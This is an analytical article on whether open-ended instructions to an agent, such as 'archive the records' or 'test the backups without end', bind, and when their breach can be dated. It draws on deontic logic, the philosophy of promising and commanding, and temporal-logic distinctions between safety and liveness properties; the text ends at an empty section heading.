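# Open-ended standing directives for AI agents: whether they bind, and when they are breached

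## What an open-ended directive is and why its breach is hard to date

An open-ended directive is an instruction that lacks a deadline for compliance, a date at which it stops applying, or both. Examples are "keep the site online" and "archive the old records". People often give such instructions to employees, contractors and, increasingly, software that acts for them, but they seldom ask on what day someone would have disobeyed. Philosophers, logicians and lawyers have asked this, and some conclude that if there is no such day, the instruction never bound anyone. On that view, many ordinary workplace instructions would not be binding.

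Suppose an office agent, which may be a clerk or a program, holds six instructions from a manager:

- (A) Archive the 2019 records.
- (B) Test the backups again and again, without end.
- (C) Keep the public page online.
- (D) Never email customers without approval.
- (E) Answer every refund request.
- (F) Improve the documentation.

None of the six directives has a date. Suppose also that the agent does badly at all of them and the manager wants to record the day it first breached each one.

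The manager can easily date breaches of C and D. If the public page goes down on 4 March, the agent breaches C that day. If the agent sends a customer an unapproved email on the afternoon of the 9th, it breaches D that afternoon. The manager may have to decide whether two minutes of maintenance count as being offline, but after that the date of any breach is clear.

A gives no date of breach to record. The records are still unarchived on 4 March, but A did not require the agent to archive them by then, and the agent can still do so on the 5th. The same reasoning applies on the 5th. B is harder to judge. The agent completes A on the day it archives the records, but it can never complete B, which calls for tests without end. Even a thousand days with no test would not rule out compliance with B, since endless tests could still follow.

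Each refund request under E is, like A, a task with no deadline, but under E the requests keep coming. Suppose ten arrive each day and the agent answers one a day, in order of arrival. It answers request number 500 on day 500, and it eventually answers every request. Yet the backlog grows by nine a day, and a customer who writes at the end of the first year waits about nine years. The manager can be sure that something has gone wrong but cannot name a customer whom the agent will never answer, or a day on which it broke the instruction.

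The problem with F is different, because nothing settles how much improvement the manager wants, or to which pages. An agent that corrects one typo has improved the documentation, and if that is not enough, no particular amount is. A deadline would solve the problem with A but only part of the problem with F. If an agent is told to improve the documentation by Friday and has done nothing by Saturday, it is clearly in breach, but if it has corrected the typo, the manager still cannot tell whether that is enough. Such goals, which do not settle in advance what or how much counts as achieving them, are indeterminate ends.

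International law has detailed rules for dating breaches, but the undated instructions do not fit them easily. Under Article 14 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, in the Centre for International Law's text, a breach by a single act occurs when the state performs the act, even if the effects continue. The unapproved email is a breach of this kind. A breach by continuing conduct lasts as long as the conduct does, so a page that stays down for three days is a three-day breach of C. Article 15 covers actions or omissions that are wrongful in aggregate, and dates the breach to the one that, taken with the others, is enough. This gives no date for B, where the agent skips test after test, because no finite number of skipped tests makes endless testing impossible. All these rules depend on Article 12, which defines a breach as conduct that does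 not conform to what the obligation requires. For A, B and E, it is hard to find a day on which the conduct fails to conform.

### Two different gaps

The term "open-ended" covers two things that an instruction may lack: a deadline for the act, and a point at which the instruction itself expires. If a manager says "archive the records by 30 June", an agent that has not done so is in breach on 1 July. If the manager instead says "archive the records" and adds "this instruction stands until 30 June", an agent that has not archived anything by 1 July no longer has an instruction to follow and has not breached one.

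An obligation may also outlast its deadline. In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which is pointless to submit after the deadline, with a traffic fine, which the driver must still pay after the due date. They also describe repeating obligations, such as a monthly mortgage payment. B would be a repeating obligation if the manager had said "test the backups every month". Each month would then have its own deadline and possible breach, although the testing would still go on for ever.

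D has no end date and may stay in force for decades, but it is about the easiest of the six to breach. It needs no deadline because the agent has no act to schedule and must refrain at every moment. Broersen's *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL, with an Application* distinguishes achievement obligations, which require an agent to bring about something that is not yet so, from maintenance obligations, which require it to preserve something that already is. A is an achievement obligation and C is a maintenance obligation. D belongs with C because, as *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) notes, a maintenance obligation can often be restated as a prohibition. Keeping the page online, for instance, means not letting it go down.

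So breach is hard to find when an instruction requires the agent to get something done but doesn't fix by when or, with F, how much. A missing end date causes a different problem. For example, an agent might keep seeking approval for every email years after the person who gave approvals has left.

### What it is for a directive to bind

A reason, in the philosophical sense, is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. An obligation is more than a reason, and Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, gives three marks of it. First, it makes sense to do something simply because one is obliged to, even if one sees nothing else to be said for it. Second, an obligation excludes certain competing considerations from deliberation, so someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend does not weigh the appeal of a later invitation. Third, guilt and blame are fitting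 if one fails without excuse, whereas a person who merely ignores a good reason may only be foolish.

A directive or promise is valid when it succeeds in giving the agent a reason or an obligation. Pruss (2017), in *Promising to sing infinitely many duets*, uses "valid" in this sense and asks whether a promise to sing duets without end gives the singer any reason to sing one. B has the same structure as that promise.

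An agent breaches a directive when it fails to comply while the directive is in force. A directive can stop being in force without any such failure. It lapses when its time, purpose or authority runs out. For example, if the manager wanted the 2019 records archived for an audit and the auditors cancel, A may lapse. The person to whom the agent owes performance can also release the agent. A breach need not end the directive. Under Article 29 of the Centre for International Law's text, a state that breaches an obligation still has the duty to perform it. Similarly, an agent that has let the page go down still has to get it back up.

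Hume found it mysterious that a promise could create an obligation through words alone, and compared this to transubstantiation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) recounts. Many philosophers now answer that people have a normative power, a power to change what someone ought to do by declaring it changed, and that they exercise it in both promising and commanding. A promisor communicates the intention of hereby taking on an obligation, while someone giving a command, according to Owens in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, communicates the intention of hereby putting the hearer under one. Owens also calls commands "instructions" and "directives".

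Pruss (2024), in *Do we have normative powers?*, considers a more deflationary account, on which no one has such a power and promises and commands only trigger standing norms, such as "do whatever you promise" and "do whatever you are validly commanded". If I promise to send you a dollar whenever your dog barks, the dog can put me under an obligation by barking, but nobody would credit the dog with a normative power. Pruss leans towards the view that people do have normative powers, because they seem able to invent new ones, but does not regard the argument as conclusive. The dispute can stay open here, because on either account there has to be something that would count as complying.

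A promisor creates an obligation by their own will, and the promisee can then hold them to it or release them, whereas the obligation to follow a command comes from someone else's will. Owens holds that people cannot command themselves, because a command also shifts responsibility to the person who gives it. For example, a soldier who confiscates a car on an officer's order can send the angry motorist to the officer. On Owens's view, breaking a promise wrongs the promisee, but he leaves open whether disobeying an order wrongs the person who gave it.

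This affects how far one can rely on the philosophy of promising, the source of several of the best-known cases. An argument about what would fulfil "I will do it some day", and when, also applies to an order with the same content. An argument based on the speaker's own choice of words is harder to apply to an order. A person who promises to do something "some day" knows what those words were meant to cover, but the agent did not choose the words of A and has to work out what the manager meant by leaving the date off.

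### When one ought, and when one ought to act

An obligation can exist at one time and concern an act at another. Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, gives the example of a lecturer who has promised to give her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday, puts off preparing it, and arrives in class without one. If "ought" implies "can", then on Wednesday it is false that she ought to hand out the list, because by then she cannot. But she has surely done something wrong. Goldman therefore gives every such statement two dates, one for when the obligation holds and one for the act. As of Tuesday night, when she could still have prepared the list, she ought to hand it out on Wednesday; as of Wednesday, it is no longer true that she ought to. She did wrong by violating the obligation she had on Tuesday. Broersen makes the same distinction, calling the time at which the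 obligation holds its validity time and the time it concerns its reference time, and blames much confusion on conflating the two.

The two dates also change what "can" means. For Goldman, a person is able now to do something later if she can now do the first act in a chain leading to it, and each act leaves her able to do the next. For example, she is able now to buy a Coke from the machine in five minutes, but if she types at her desk for another minute, someone else will take the last can and she will lose that ability.

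In this form, A gives a date for the obligation, which runs from the moment the manager speaks, but no date for the act. A could be read as requiring the agent to archive on some particular day. There would then be a day of breach, but no way to tell which day it is. A could also be read as requiring only that the agent archive on some day or other, which fits the manager's words better but leaves archiving optional on any single day. Goldman could work back from the empty-handed Wednesday to the fault on Tuesday night, but A sets no day by which the archiving must be done, so there is no similar starting point for dating the breach.

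Not archiving is an omission, which makes the breach harder to date. Goldman sets aside, in a footnote, the hypothesis that omissions have no date or span more than a moment, and Briggs, Harner and colleagues (2019) report that some theories of causation treat omissions as non-events with no location in space or time. Yet ordinary speakers who are told that not charging a phone caused it to die readily infer that the failure to charge came first. An omission is usually dated to when the act was due. The lecturer's omission is dated to Wednesday because the list was due that day.

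### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty can now be put as a conflict between three claims about A:

1. The directive binds the agent.
2. If a directive binds an agent, there is some time at which the agent could be in breach of it.
3. There is no time at which the agent could be in breach of this one.

Anyone who accepts two of these has to reject the third. Yet each has something going for it.

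Ordinary practice supports the claim that A binds. A manager who finds the 2019 records untouched after ten years will not be satisfied if the agent says it intends to deal with them eventually.

The claim that binding requires a possible time of breach draws on an idea that Broersen says most logicians of obligation would accept, that "obligations that cannot be violated are no obligations at all". In *The Error Condition*, Fix states the general idea as a test: a principle sets a norm for an agent's conduct only if it is possible for that agent to err under it. Fruit that fell too fast would falsify a formulation of the law of gravity, whereas someone who drives on the left side of Route 66 violates American traffic law without falsifying it. How much the test demands is disputed. Lavin, whose work Fix discusses, prefers a lenient reading on which it is enough that some possible agent could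 violate the principle, since a stricter reading would leave no room for a perfectly rational agent who never errs. But A fails even the lenient test, because even the most idle agent imaginable would have no day of breach.

However, Fix's test does not by itself support the claim about time, because it requires that error be possible but not that the error have a date. An agent that never archived the records would have failed to do what A requires, even though there would be no day by which it had already failed. Dignum and colleagues describe a position close to this one for the case where a deadline never arrives, in which the agent must still comply at some point, however far off. Someone who holds this position can accept that binding requires the possibility of error and still deny that the error needs a date.

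Broersen's example of an obligation to stop smoking at some time in the future illustrates the claim that A has no possible time of breach. Whenever anyone complains, the smoker can reply that he has not stopped yet but eventually will. The agent can say the same about archiving the records, as long as they still exist and it can still archive them. B and E raise the conflict too. F also raises it, but there the manager can identify neither the shortfall nor the day of breach, so a solution that only supplies a date will not fully resolve it. C and D do not raise the conflict, because each has a possible time of breach.

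The main views differ over which claim to give up. Broersen holds that an instruction to achieve something generally binds only if it has a deadline, or some other condition whose arrival would show that the agent has failed. Pruss would deny that B binds, but only for an agent whose sole choice each day is whether to run a test, and that can't form a habit or set up a schedule that would make later tests more likely. On a last-chance view, the breach occurs when the agent loses or destroys its final opportunity to comply, as when a borrower burns the library book. Another view dates the breach by reading an unstated limit into the manager's words, such as a reasonable time, or by letting the manager set a limit afterwards. The remaining view keeps the link between binding and breach but reinterprets "some time", so that a breach may occur over a whole stretch of time, even an endless one,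 without occurring at any moment within it.

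## Whether an instruction with no end gives a reason to act today

Instruction B, to test the backups again and again without end, raises a doubt that comes before any question about the date of breach. It may give the agent no reason to run a test today, or on any other day. Pruss develops the doubt through a parallel case. Two people are going to live forever in heaven, and one promises the other that they will sing duets together infinitely many times. The singer then considers whether to sing on one particular day, 1 September 2060. The argument against having any reason to do so has four steps:

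1. A valid promise gives reasons, and these are reasons to do things that contribute to keeping it.
2. Singing on infinitely many days is logically equivalent to singing on infinitely many days other than 1 September 2060.
3. A duet on 1 September 2060 contributes nothing to singing on infinitely many other days. Given the equivalence, it contributes nothing to singing on infinitely many days either.
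4. So the promise gives the singer no reason to sing on that day.

Nothing here depends on the date, so the same holds for every day.

The second step is that removing one day from an infinite collection leaves it infinite, and adding one day to a finite collection leaves it finite. So if the agent holding B will run infinitely many tests after today, it will comply whether or not it tests today, and if it will run only finitely many, testing today will not make it comply.

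### A schedule or a habit as the way out

Pruss thinks the promise gives no reason to sing but can still give a reason to do something else that leads to infinitely many duets. The singer could make a second promise, to sing every Wednesday for eternity, which would give an ordinary reason to sing each Wednesday and help to keep the first promise. The schedule could also be every 1 January, or every 1 January in a prime-numbered year. Pruss finds it hard to say which the singer should choose, but thinks there is reason to choose one or to form a habit of singing. The original promise fails only if no such step is available and the singer has to decide each day separately whether to sing.

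The agent holding B can do something similar by scheduling a test for every Monday. That calendar entry contributes to B although no single test does. The equivalence still holds if we remove any finite number of days, so B gives no more reason to test at some point in the first ten years than to test today. But it fails if we remove all Mondays, because an agent that tested only on Mondays would run infinitely many tests and none of them on other days. Only something that affects infinitely many days, such as a schedule or habit, can contribute to B.

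Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reach a similar answer about Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on an infinite series of occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of them. He is certain that no choice will influence later ones, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". They argue that he was irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start to say "1" every time and didn't. He made no mistake if he couldn't form that intention, or if he formed it and it failed to take hold. They do not accept that a series of choices can be irrational when no choice in it is. Someone who does accept this could blame Fred for the whole series, much as one might say that the agent breached its directive over a stretch of time but not on any particular day.

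A very weak habit would be enough to comply with B. In a footnote crediting Jamie Dreier, Arntzenius and colleagues observe that if someone has an independent 0.0000001 chance of doing something on each occasion, then with probability 1 they will do it infinitely often. An agent with that chance of testing the backups each day would almost certainly comply, but it would go more than 27,000 years between tests on average, and no manager would be content with that. B gives the agent a reason to adopt some schedule but no reason to prefer testing weekly to testing once a century, so the agent has to work out the frequency from what it knows about the manager's purposes.

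### How far the argument reaches

This argument does not apply to the other five instructions. Archiving the 2019 records on some day is not equivalent to archiving them on some day other than today, because an agent could archive them today, once and for all. Archiving today therefore contributes to A by completing it. E requires the agent to answer every request, including request number 12, and answering the others does not make up for leaving that one out. C and D apply at every moment, so the agent cannot skip any moment and still comply. F does not require infinitely many improvements.

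An instruction can also go on for ever without raising the problem. Pruss (2014), in *A divine command and an open future*, imagines God commanding Adam and Eve to pray for at least a minute on each of infinitely many Sabbaths. Missing one Sabbath is enough to break that command, just as missing one Monday would break "Test the backups every Monday, for ever". B raises the problem because it requires infinitely many tests without saying when any of them should happen.

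Suppose the manager had instead asked for 100 tests, each on a different day, again with no deadline. An agent that tests today and on 99 other days has met this quota, but it has not run 100 tests on days other than today, so the equivalence fails. Today's test reduces the number still to do from 100 to 99. Under B that number is infinite before and after today's test, and would still be infinite after a million tests. A quota of a billion works like the quota of 100 because it is also finite. Unlike B on its own, the quota gives the agent some reason to test today, though no more than to test tomorrow, since either test would count the same.

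Pruss also stipulates that his singers live forever, but backup systems wear out and companies close. If the company will retire the system after 1,000 days, nobody can test it infinitely often. The manager must then have meant something else by "without end", perhaps a test every week for as long as the system runs, and the argument does not apply to that instruction.

### Whether a reason to act has to be a reason to contribute

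Many people will still feel that the agent has some reason to test today. That feeling comes partly from the chance that last night's backup is corrupt, which a test would reveal, but this would be a reason to test even if the manager had never given the instruction. To find a reason that comes from B, one has to reject either Pruss's third step, by holding that today's test does contribute, or his first, by holding that a promise or instruction can give reasons to do things that contribute nothing.

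One way to reject the first step is to treat today's test as part of a larger pattern of action. Woodard, in *Pragmatism and Teleology*, argues that there can be a reason to do something because it belongs to a good pattern, whatever its effects. The pattern may involve many people, or one person over time. Woodard thinks such a reason can exist even if the others involved are unwilling to do their parts, though most philosophers who believe in pattern-based reasons disagree. In the case of B, the others are the agent's future selves, so on this view the agent could have a reason to test today even if it were never going to test again.

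Many patterns would satisfy B, such as testing every Monday or testing every Tuesday. For any pattern that includes today's test, another leaves it out and satisfies B just as well. Woodard concedes in a note that pattern-based reasoning can be indeterminate in this way. For example, it would be just as good for every driver in the world to drive on the left as on the right. B therefore gives no pattern-based reason to test today in particular until the agent settles on one of the patterns. That amounts to adopting a schedule, which was Pruss's solution.

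The reply also faces a more general problem. Dietz (2023), in *Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster*, starts from the natural thought that the weight of a pattern-based reason is proportional to the value of the pattern. Suppose two people could save a very large group by both doing one thing, but the first has already decided to do another. The second can now save a hundred people by doing the same as the first, or save nobody by doing their part in the better plan. If the group is large enough, the pattern-based reason outweighs the reason to save the hundred, which is absurd. Dietz reports that this argument persuaded Woodard to abandon the view that there are reasons to take part in patterns that others will not complete.

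On that retreat, the agent has a pattern-based reason to test today for B's sake only if it will in fact test infinitely often, and then it will comply with B whether or not it tests today. Dietz finds a similar difficulty with patterns that people do complete. He adapts a case of Derek Parfit's in which someone can either join a rescue of a hundred miners that would succeed without them or save ten other people alone. If the reason to join grows with the number of miners, then with enough miners one ought to join and let the ten die. Similarly, the value of an endless series of tests may have no upper limit, so the reason to run today's unnecessary test could outweigh the need to get the public page back online. Dietz's remedy is to let sufficiently weighty reasons from an act's own effects override pattern-based ones. Restoring the page would then take priority, but the remedy would not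 explain why today's test matters for complying with B.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that taking part can supply the missing reason at all. She uses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop, too little to notice. Telling someone that they would be doing their part doesn't explain why they should add a useless pint, because a useless act is not obviously part of anything. And if adding to the water were enough, a single drop would do as well as a pint. Likewise, if taking part is all that counts in B, the agent could take part by opening one backup file and closing it again.

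Nefsky's own solution is closer to rejecting the third step. She thinks an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. On her view, as Fanciullo describes it in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, an act that could be part of the cause of an outcome helps if the outcome might still happen but might also fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in that way. Today's test seems to qualify, because the agent might test for ever or might stop, and if it stops, B fails for lack of tests. But today's test leaves as many tests to run as before, unlike each pint in the desert or each test towards the quota of 100, which leaves one fewer.

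Fanciullo's main objection also applies here. He replaces the other donors with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none, and thinks most people would then see no point in adding their own. Suppose that from tomorrow a switch will either start daily backup tests that never stop or prevent all further tests. Either way, a test by hand today is pointless as far as B is concerned. An agent is in much the same position if its later choices do not depend on today's choice.

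A clerk or program that decides by the same rule every morning might reason differently, because skipping today's test is evidence that it will skip all the later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which infinitely many advisers each make one decision in a separate cubicle. An adviser who thinks the others are like him can treat his own choice as evidence of theirs. This evidence gives him a reason under evidential decision theory, which assesses an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes. Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reason because they are causal decision theorists, who hold that only an act's effects matter. Whether today's test "contributes" to B therefore depends partly on an unsettled dispute in decision theory. The third step holds on the causal reading, which is the more natural one for Pruss's argument.

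### Whether a schedule the agent sets for itself binds it

If the agent's reason to test on Monday comes from a schedule, the schedule may not bind it, because the agent wrote the calendar entry and can delete it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces this worry to Hobbes, who held that a sovereign is not subject to the civil law because the sovereign can repeal it: "he is free, that can be free when he will". In the twentieth century Marcus Singer used this idea to argue against all duties to oneself. He reasoned that anyone who is owed a duty can waive it, so a person could waive a duty to themselves whenever they liked, and he thought that something one can escape at will is not a duty.

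Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, replies that being able to get free of a duty is different from already being free of it. A student who can drop a course still has to attend until they sign the form. Muñoz takes the point from G. A. Cohen, who made it against Hobbes, and from Connie Rosati, who observed that a promisee can usually release a promisor at any time, yet nobody infers that the promise was never binding. If this is right, an agent that skips the test on Monday without first changing the calendar has broken its own schedule that day. It has not breached B by doing so, because it can still satisfy B.

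But the reply does not help if the agent changes the calendar before a test is due. Every Sunday night, it could move the first test from the next day to the Monday after. It would then never run a test, even though it never skipped one that was still in its calendar.

Whether a rational agent would do this depends on whether it loses anything by running the tests. Fred loses nothing by saying "1", so he has no motive to abandon his intention. Eve does have a motive in another of Arntzenius and colleagues' puzzles. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She declares that she will take the first million and stop. But taking the next piece would get her more apple and would not by itself get her expelled, so she has compelling reason to break her plan, and the same is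 true of every piece after that. If each backup test takes an hour, the agent is in Eve's position. Skipping any one test saves an hour and makes no difference to B, so whatever schedule the agent adopted, each Monday it does better to skip that day's test.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve can end up outside the Garden without ever having been irrational. On their view, she lacks the ability to bind herself, or at least to make her present choice influence her later ones. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) suggests rejecting their principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The manager does not need to settle this, since the backups go untested on either view.

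The manager needs a schedule that the agent will not keep rewriting. A strong habit might be enough, or an automatic job that the agent cannot cancel. Pruss's singer instead relies on a promise to the other person to sing every Wednesday, which only that person can waive. The agent can likewise promise the manager that it will test the backups every Monday. Once the manager accepts, each test has a date, and the agent can no longer get out of it by editing its calendar.

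This doesn't settle when the agent must commit to a schedule. Setting one is a single act that, if the schedule holds, ensures the agent follows B from then on. So B, like A, gives the agent a reason to do one thing at some point, and the agent can put off setting a schedule just as it can put off archiving the records.

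## The view that nothing is breached until a deadline passes

Some people who build formal models of obligation hold that an agent breaches an instruction to get something done when a deadline passes and the thing is still undone. On this view, an agent can never breach such an instruction if it has no deadline. An agent that has archived nothing and scheduled no tests could therefore argue that it is not late, because nobody told it when to do either.

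### How a compliance program treats a missing deadline

A program that checks compliance has to return an answer for every obligation on any date, so its designers must decide how to treat obligations without deadlines. Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, built such a program for GUCON, a framework for rules about data use, and illustrated it with an imaginary hospital. A doctor must sign the diagnostic report within 12 hours of a patient's discharge. The patient must sign her discharge form before the scheduled end of her stay. The doctor must also share a treatment plan with her once her lab results are ready, and this obligation has a start time but no deadline.

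The program reads the record on a given date and assigns each obligation that applies to one or more states:

- Active: the date falls between the start time and the deadline.
- Fulfilled: the agent did the required act between those two times.
- Not satisfied: the obligation is active and the agent has not yet done the act.
- Expired: the date is later than the deadline.
- Violated: the date is later than the deadline and the agent has not done the act.

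The states overlap. If the doctor signs the report after two hours, then by the next day the obligation is both fulfilled and expired.

The model treats a missing deadline as infinity. No date is later than infinity, so the obligation to share the treatment plan can never expire and the doctor can never violate it, as Akaichi and colleagues state explicitly. In their test cases, the expected answer for a doctor who has not shared the plan is "active, not satisfied", however long ago the lab results came in. They call a body of records compliant if no obligation in it is both expired and violated, so a hospital would be compliant even if the doctor had withheld the plan for thirty years.

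Akaichi and colleagues' model offers one way to resolve the conflict between the three claims about A, the instruction to archive the 2019 records. In the model, the obligation stays active, so the instruction binds, but the agent could never be in breach of it. The model is therefore incompatible with the claim that a binding instruction must have a possible time of breach. Broersen keeps that claim and denies that the instruction binds.

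### What a finite record can settle

Temporal logic, which computer scientists use to state requirements on how a system behaves over time, provides a reason beyond programming convenience for putting infinity in the deadline field. In its simplest form, it treats behaviour as an endless sequence of states, for instance one per day. G p ("always p") means that p holds in every state from now on. F p ("eventually p") means that p holds in at least one state, now or later. Combining them gives GF p, which means that at every point p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often.

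A requirement is then the set of endless sequences that comply with it. But a manager only ever has the record up to today. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) works out what a monitor, a program that reads the record as it grows, can conclude. If every possible continuation of the record complies, the monitor can report "true". If no continuation complies, it can report "false". Otherwise it returns a question mark, which the paper treats as the absence of a verdict so far and not as a third truth value.

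The table applies this to the manager's instructions, with "fulfilled" in place of "true" and "breached" in place of "false". The letter a stands for archiving the records, b for a backup test, c for the page being online, d for an unapproved email to a customer, r for the arrival of a refund request and s for the answer to it. The symbol ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then". The operator F is unrelated to instruction F.

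| Instruction | Formula | Can a monitor report "fulfilled"? | Can a monitor report "breached"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Archive the 2019 records | F a | Yes, once the agent archives them | Never |
| A, within k days | F≤k a | Yes, once the agent archives them in time | Yes, after day k |
| B. Test the backups without end | GF b | Never | Never |
| C. Keep the page online | G c | Never | Yes, when the page goes down |
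| D. Never email without approval | G ¬d | Never | Yes, when the agent sends such an email |
| E. Answer every refund request | G(r → F s) | Never | Never |
| E, within 48 hours | G(r → F≤48 s) | Never | Yes, when a request has waited more than 48 hours |

Strictly, E needs a separate copy of its formula for each request, or else an answer to one customer would count as an answer to everyone waiting. Instruction F, to improve the documentation, has no formula because nobody has settled which states would count as improved. If one corrected typo were enough, F would have the same form as A.

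Amjad and colleagues discuss the formula for E directly and conclude that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property". Whatever the record so far, the full history will break the requirement if requests keep arriving and nobody ever answers them, and will meet it if the agent answers everything from tomorrow onwards. Because both continuations are always possible, the monitor always returns a question mark.

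B fails for a related reason. A monitor could confirm that an agent has run at least 100 tests, or at least a million, but B requires the agent to meet every such quota. Amjad and colleagues use this construction to show that a monitor may be unable to confirm a combination of infinitely many requirements, even if it can confirm each one.

A is in a better position than B or E because, although a monitor can never report a breach, the agent can comply conclusively on any day by archiving the records. One day's violation is enough to breach C or D, but even an agent that has never sent an unapproved email can be certified as fully compliant only if the instruction ends.

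### Safety, liveness and what they have to do with dates

The instructions that a monitor can catch an agent breaching are what computer scientists call safety properties, and the others are liveness properties. Roughly, a safety property forbids something bad, and a liveness property demands something good. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the example of a lift. The requirement that the lift arrive only at floors where someone has called it is a safety property, and the requirement that it eventually go to every such floor is a liveness property. A passenger on the third floor can catch the lift arriving uncalled, but if she calls it, she cannot show that it will never come, however long she waits.

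Alpern and Schneider made this precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Let P be a requirement, σ an endless sequence of states, and σᵢ the first i states of σ.

- P is a safety property if, whenever σ breaks P, there is some i such that no continuation of σᵢ meets P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite record has at least one continuation that meets P.

When an agent breaks a safety property, a bad thing happens, and Alpern and Schneider write that "there is an identifiable point at which it happens". A liveness property has no such point, because however long the record of its actions, the agent could still comply later. C and D are safety properties, and A, B and E are liveness properties. A better monitor would not find a breach of A, because the records contain none.

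Alpern and Schneider's main theorem is that every requirement combines a safety property with a liveness property, either of which may be trivial. There is therefore no third kind of requirement that could be breached on a particular day without forbidding anything.

Broersen's smoker undertakes to stop at some time in the future. If stopping has to be for good, his undertaking has the same form as an example in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), in which a process performs one action for a while and then switches to another for ever. The safety part of the undertaking is that he never smokes again once he has stopped, and the liveness part is that he stops at some point. If he gives up in March and lights a cigarette on 10 April, he breaks the safety part that day. If he never gives up, he breaks only the liveness part, and there is no date on which he does so.

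To prove this for any requirement P, let the safety part allow every history that never reaches a point where P can no longer be met. For the smoker, these are the histories in which he stops for good, plus one extra, in which he smokes for ever. Let the second part exclude only the extra histories, those that the safety part allows but P does not, so that the two parts together are equivalent to P. The second part is a liveness property if every finite record has a continuation that meets it. If the record can still be continued so as to meet P, that continuation also meets the second part. If it cannot, the record has already broken the safety part, so none of its continuations is an extra history and all of them meet the second part.

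The theorem provides the best argument for the deadline view. An agent can be in breach of an instruction on a particular day only if it has violated the instruction's safety part. "Archive the records" has no meaningful safety part, so someone has to add one, and a deadline is the most familiar way to do that. A required order of steps also works. "Archive the records before you delete the originals" has no date in it, but an agent is in breach as soon as it deletes an original before archiving the records.

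The argument applies to all the agent's instructions taken together, not to each one separately. Alpern and Schneider also prove that any requirement is the combination of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible states. As an artificial example, suppose the manager issues two instructions. The first is to either keep the page online always or, from some point on, keep the account closed. The second is to either keep the page online always or, from some point on, keep the account open. If the page goes down on 4 March, the agent can still comply with either instruction, but not with both, because the account can't end up both permanently closed and permanently open. The agent has therefore breached the two instructions taken together on 4 March, although it has not breached either one individually.

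### What a stated limit does, and what an unstated one does not

Suppose the manager changes E to "answer every refund request within 48 hours". The following record of one request compares the two versions.

| Time | What the record contains | E as first given | E within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The request arrives | No verdict | No verdict |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | No answer | No verdict | No verdict, 24 hours left |
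| Wednesday, just after 09:00 | No answer | No verdict | Breached |
| Thursday, 15:00 | The agent answers | No verdict | Still breached |

Any breach of the new version will appear in this way, at the first moment when some request has waited more than 48 hours, so the new version is a safety property. It no longer contains the word "eventually". If time moves in hourly steps, "answered within two hours" means answered now, at the next step, or at the one after that, and a 48-hour deadline only makes the list longer.

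The new version has no calendar date and may stay in force indefinitely. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, argue that many of the rules people live by have this form, with a time limit that starts when an event occurs. Their examples include a seller who must supply an order within 48 hours of acknowledged payment and a robot that must start sweeping no later than five minutes after the snow stops. On their account, the agent violates the rule if it fails to act within the time limit.

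Software for timed logic also treats the two versions of E differently. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Srivathsan and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a procedure that checks whether any sequence of events could satisfy a given formula. The procedure tracks a pending obligation's age and a guess at the time left until the awaited event. As time passes, the age rises and the guess falls, and the procedure cannot let time run past the point where the guess reaches zero while the obligation is outstanding. If the formula sets no upper limit, the age still rises, but the component for time left is inactive.

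Managers often have some limit in mind without knowing the number. According to *From liveness to promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007), system designers do the same when they write "eventually" and mean "within k steps" for some unstated k. They may have good reason to leave k out, because it can depend on a system that nobody has built yet. The paper therefore adds an operator for "promptly eventually". A system satisfies a formula containing this operator if there is a single k such that, in every possible run, the awaited event always happens within k steps.

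This is a stronger requirement than plain "eventually". An agent that may wait any number of days before archiving the records, but always archives them in the end, satisfies A but not the prompt version of A, because no single k bounds the wait across all possible runs.

But the prompt version gives the manager no date of breach. Kupferman and colleagues observe that promptness plays no role in a single run. If the agent archives the records at all, it does so after some finite number of days, and that number is itself a bound. If the agent has not archived them after 1,000 days, the bound k may be 1,001.

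The prompt version of E is more useful, since one run contains many requests. The agent that receives ten requests a day and answers one satisfies plain E, because it answers every request eventually. But request number n waits about 0.9n days, so the waits eventually exceed any limit k, and the agent's endless run as a whole breaks the prompt version. That captures what seemed wrong with its conduct. The manager still cannot say when the agent went wrong, however. On day 500 the longest wait so far is 450 days, which is consistent with a limit of 500, and on any later day the waits so far will be consistent with some larger limit.

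Promptness is therefore more useful for examining an agent's design than for reading its log. Kupferman and colleagues show that, for finite-state systems, checking promptness is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary temporal formulas.

### After the deadline, and the next one

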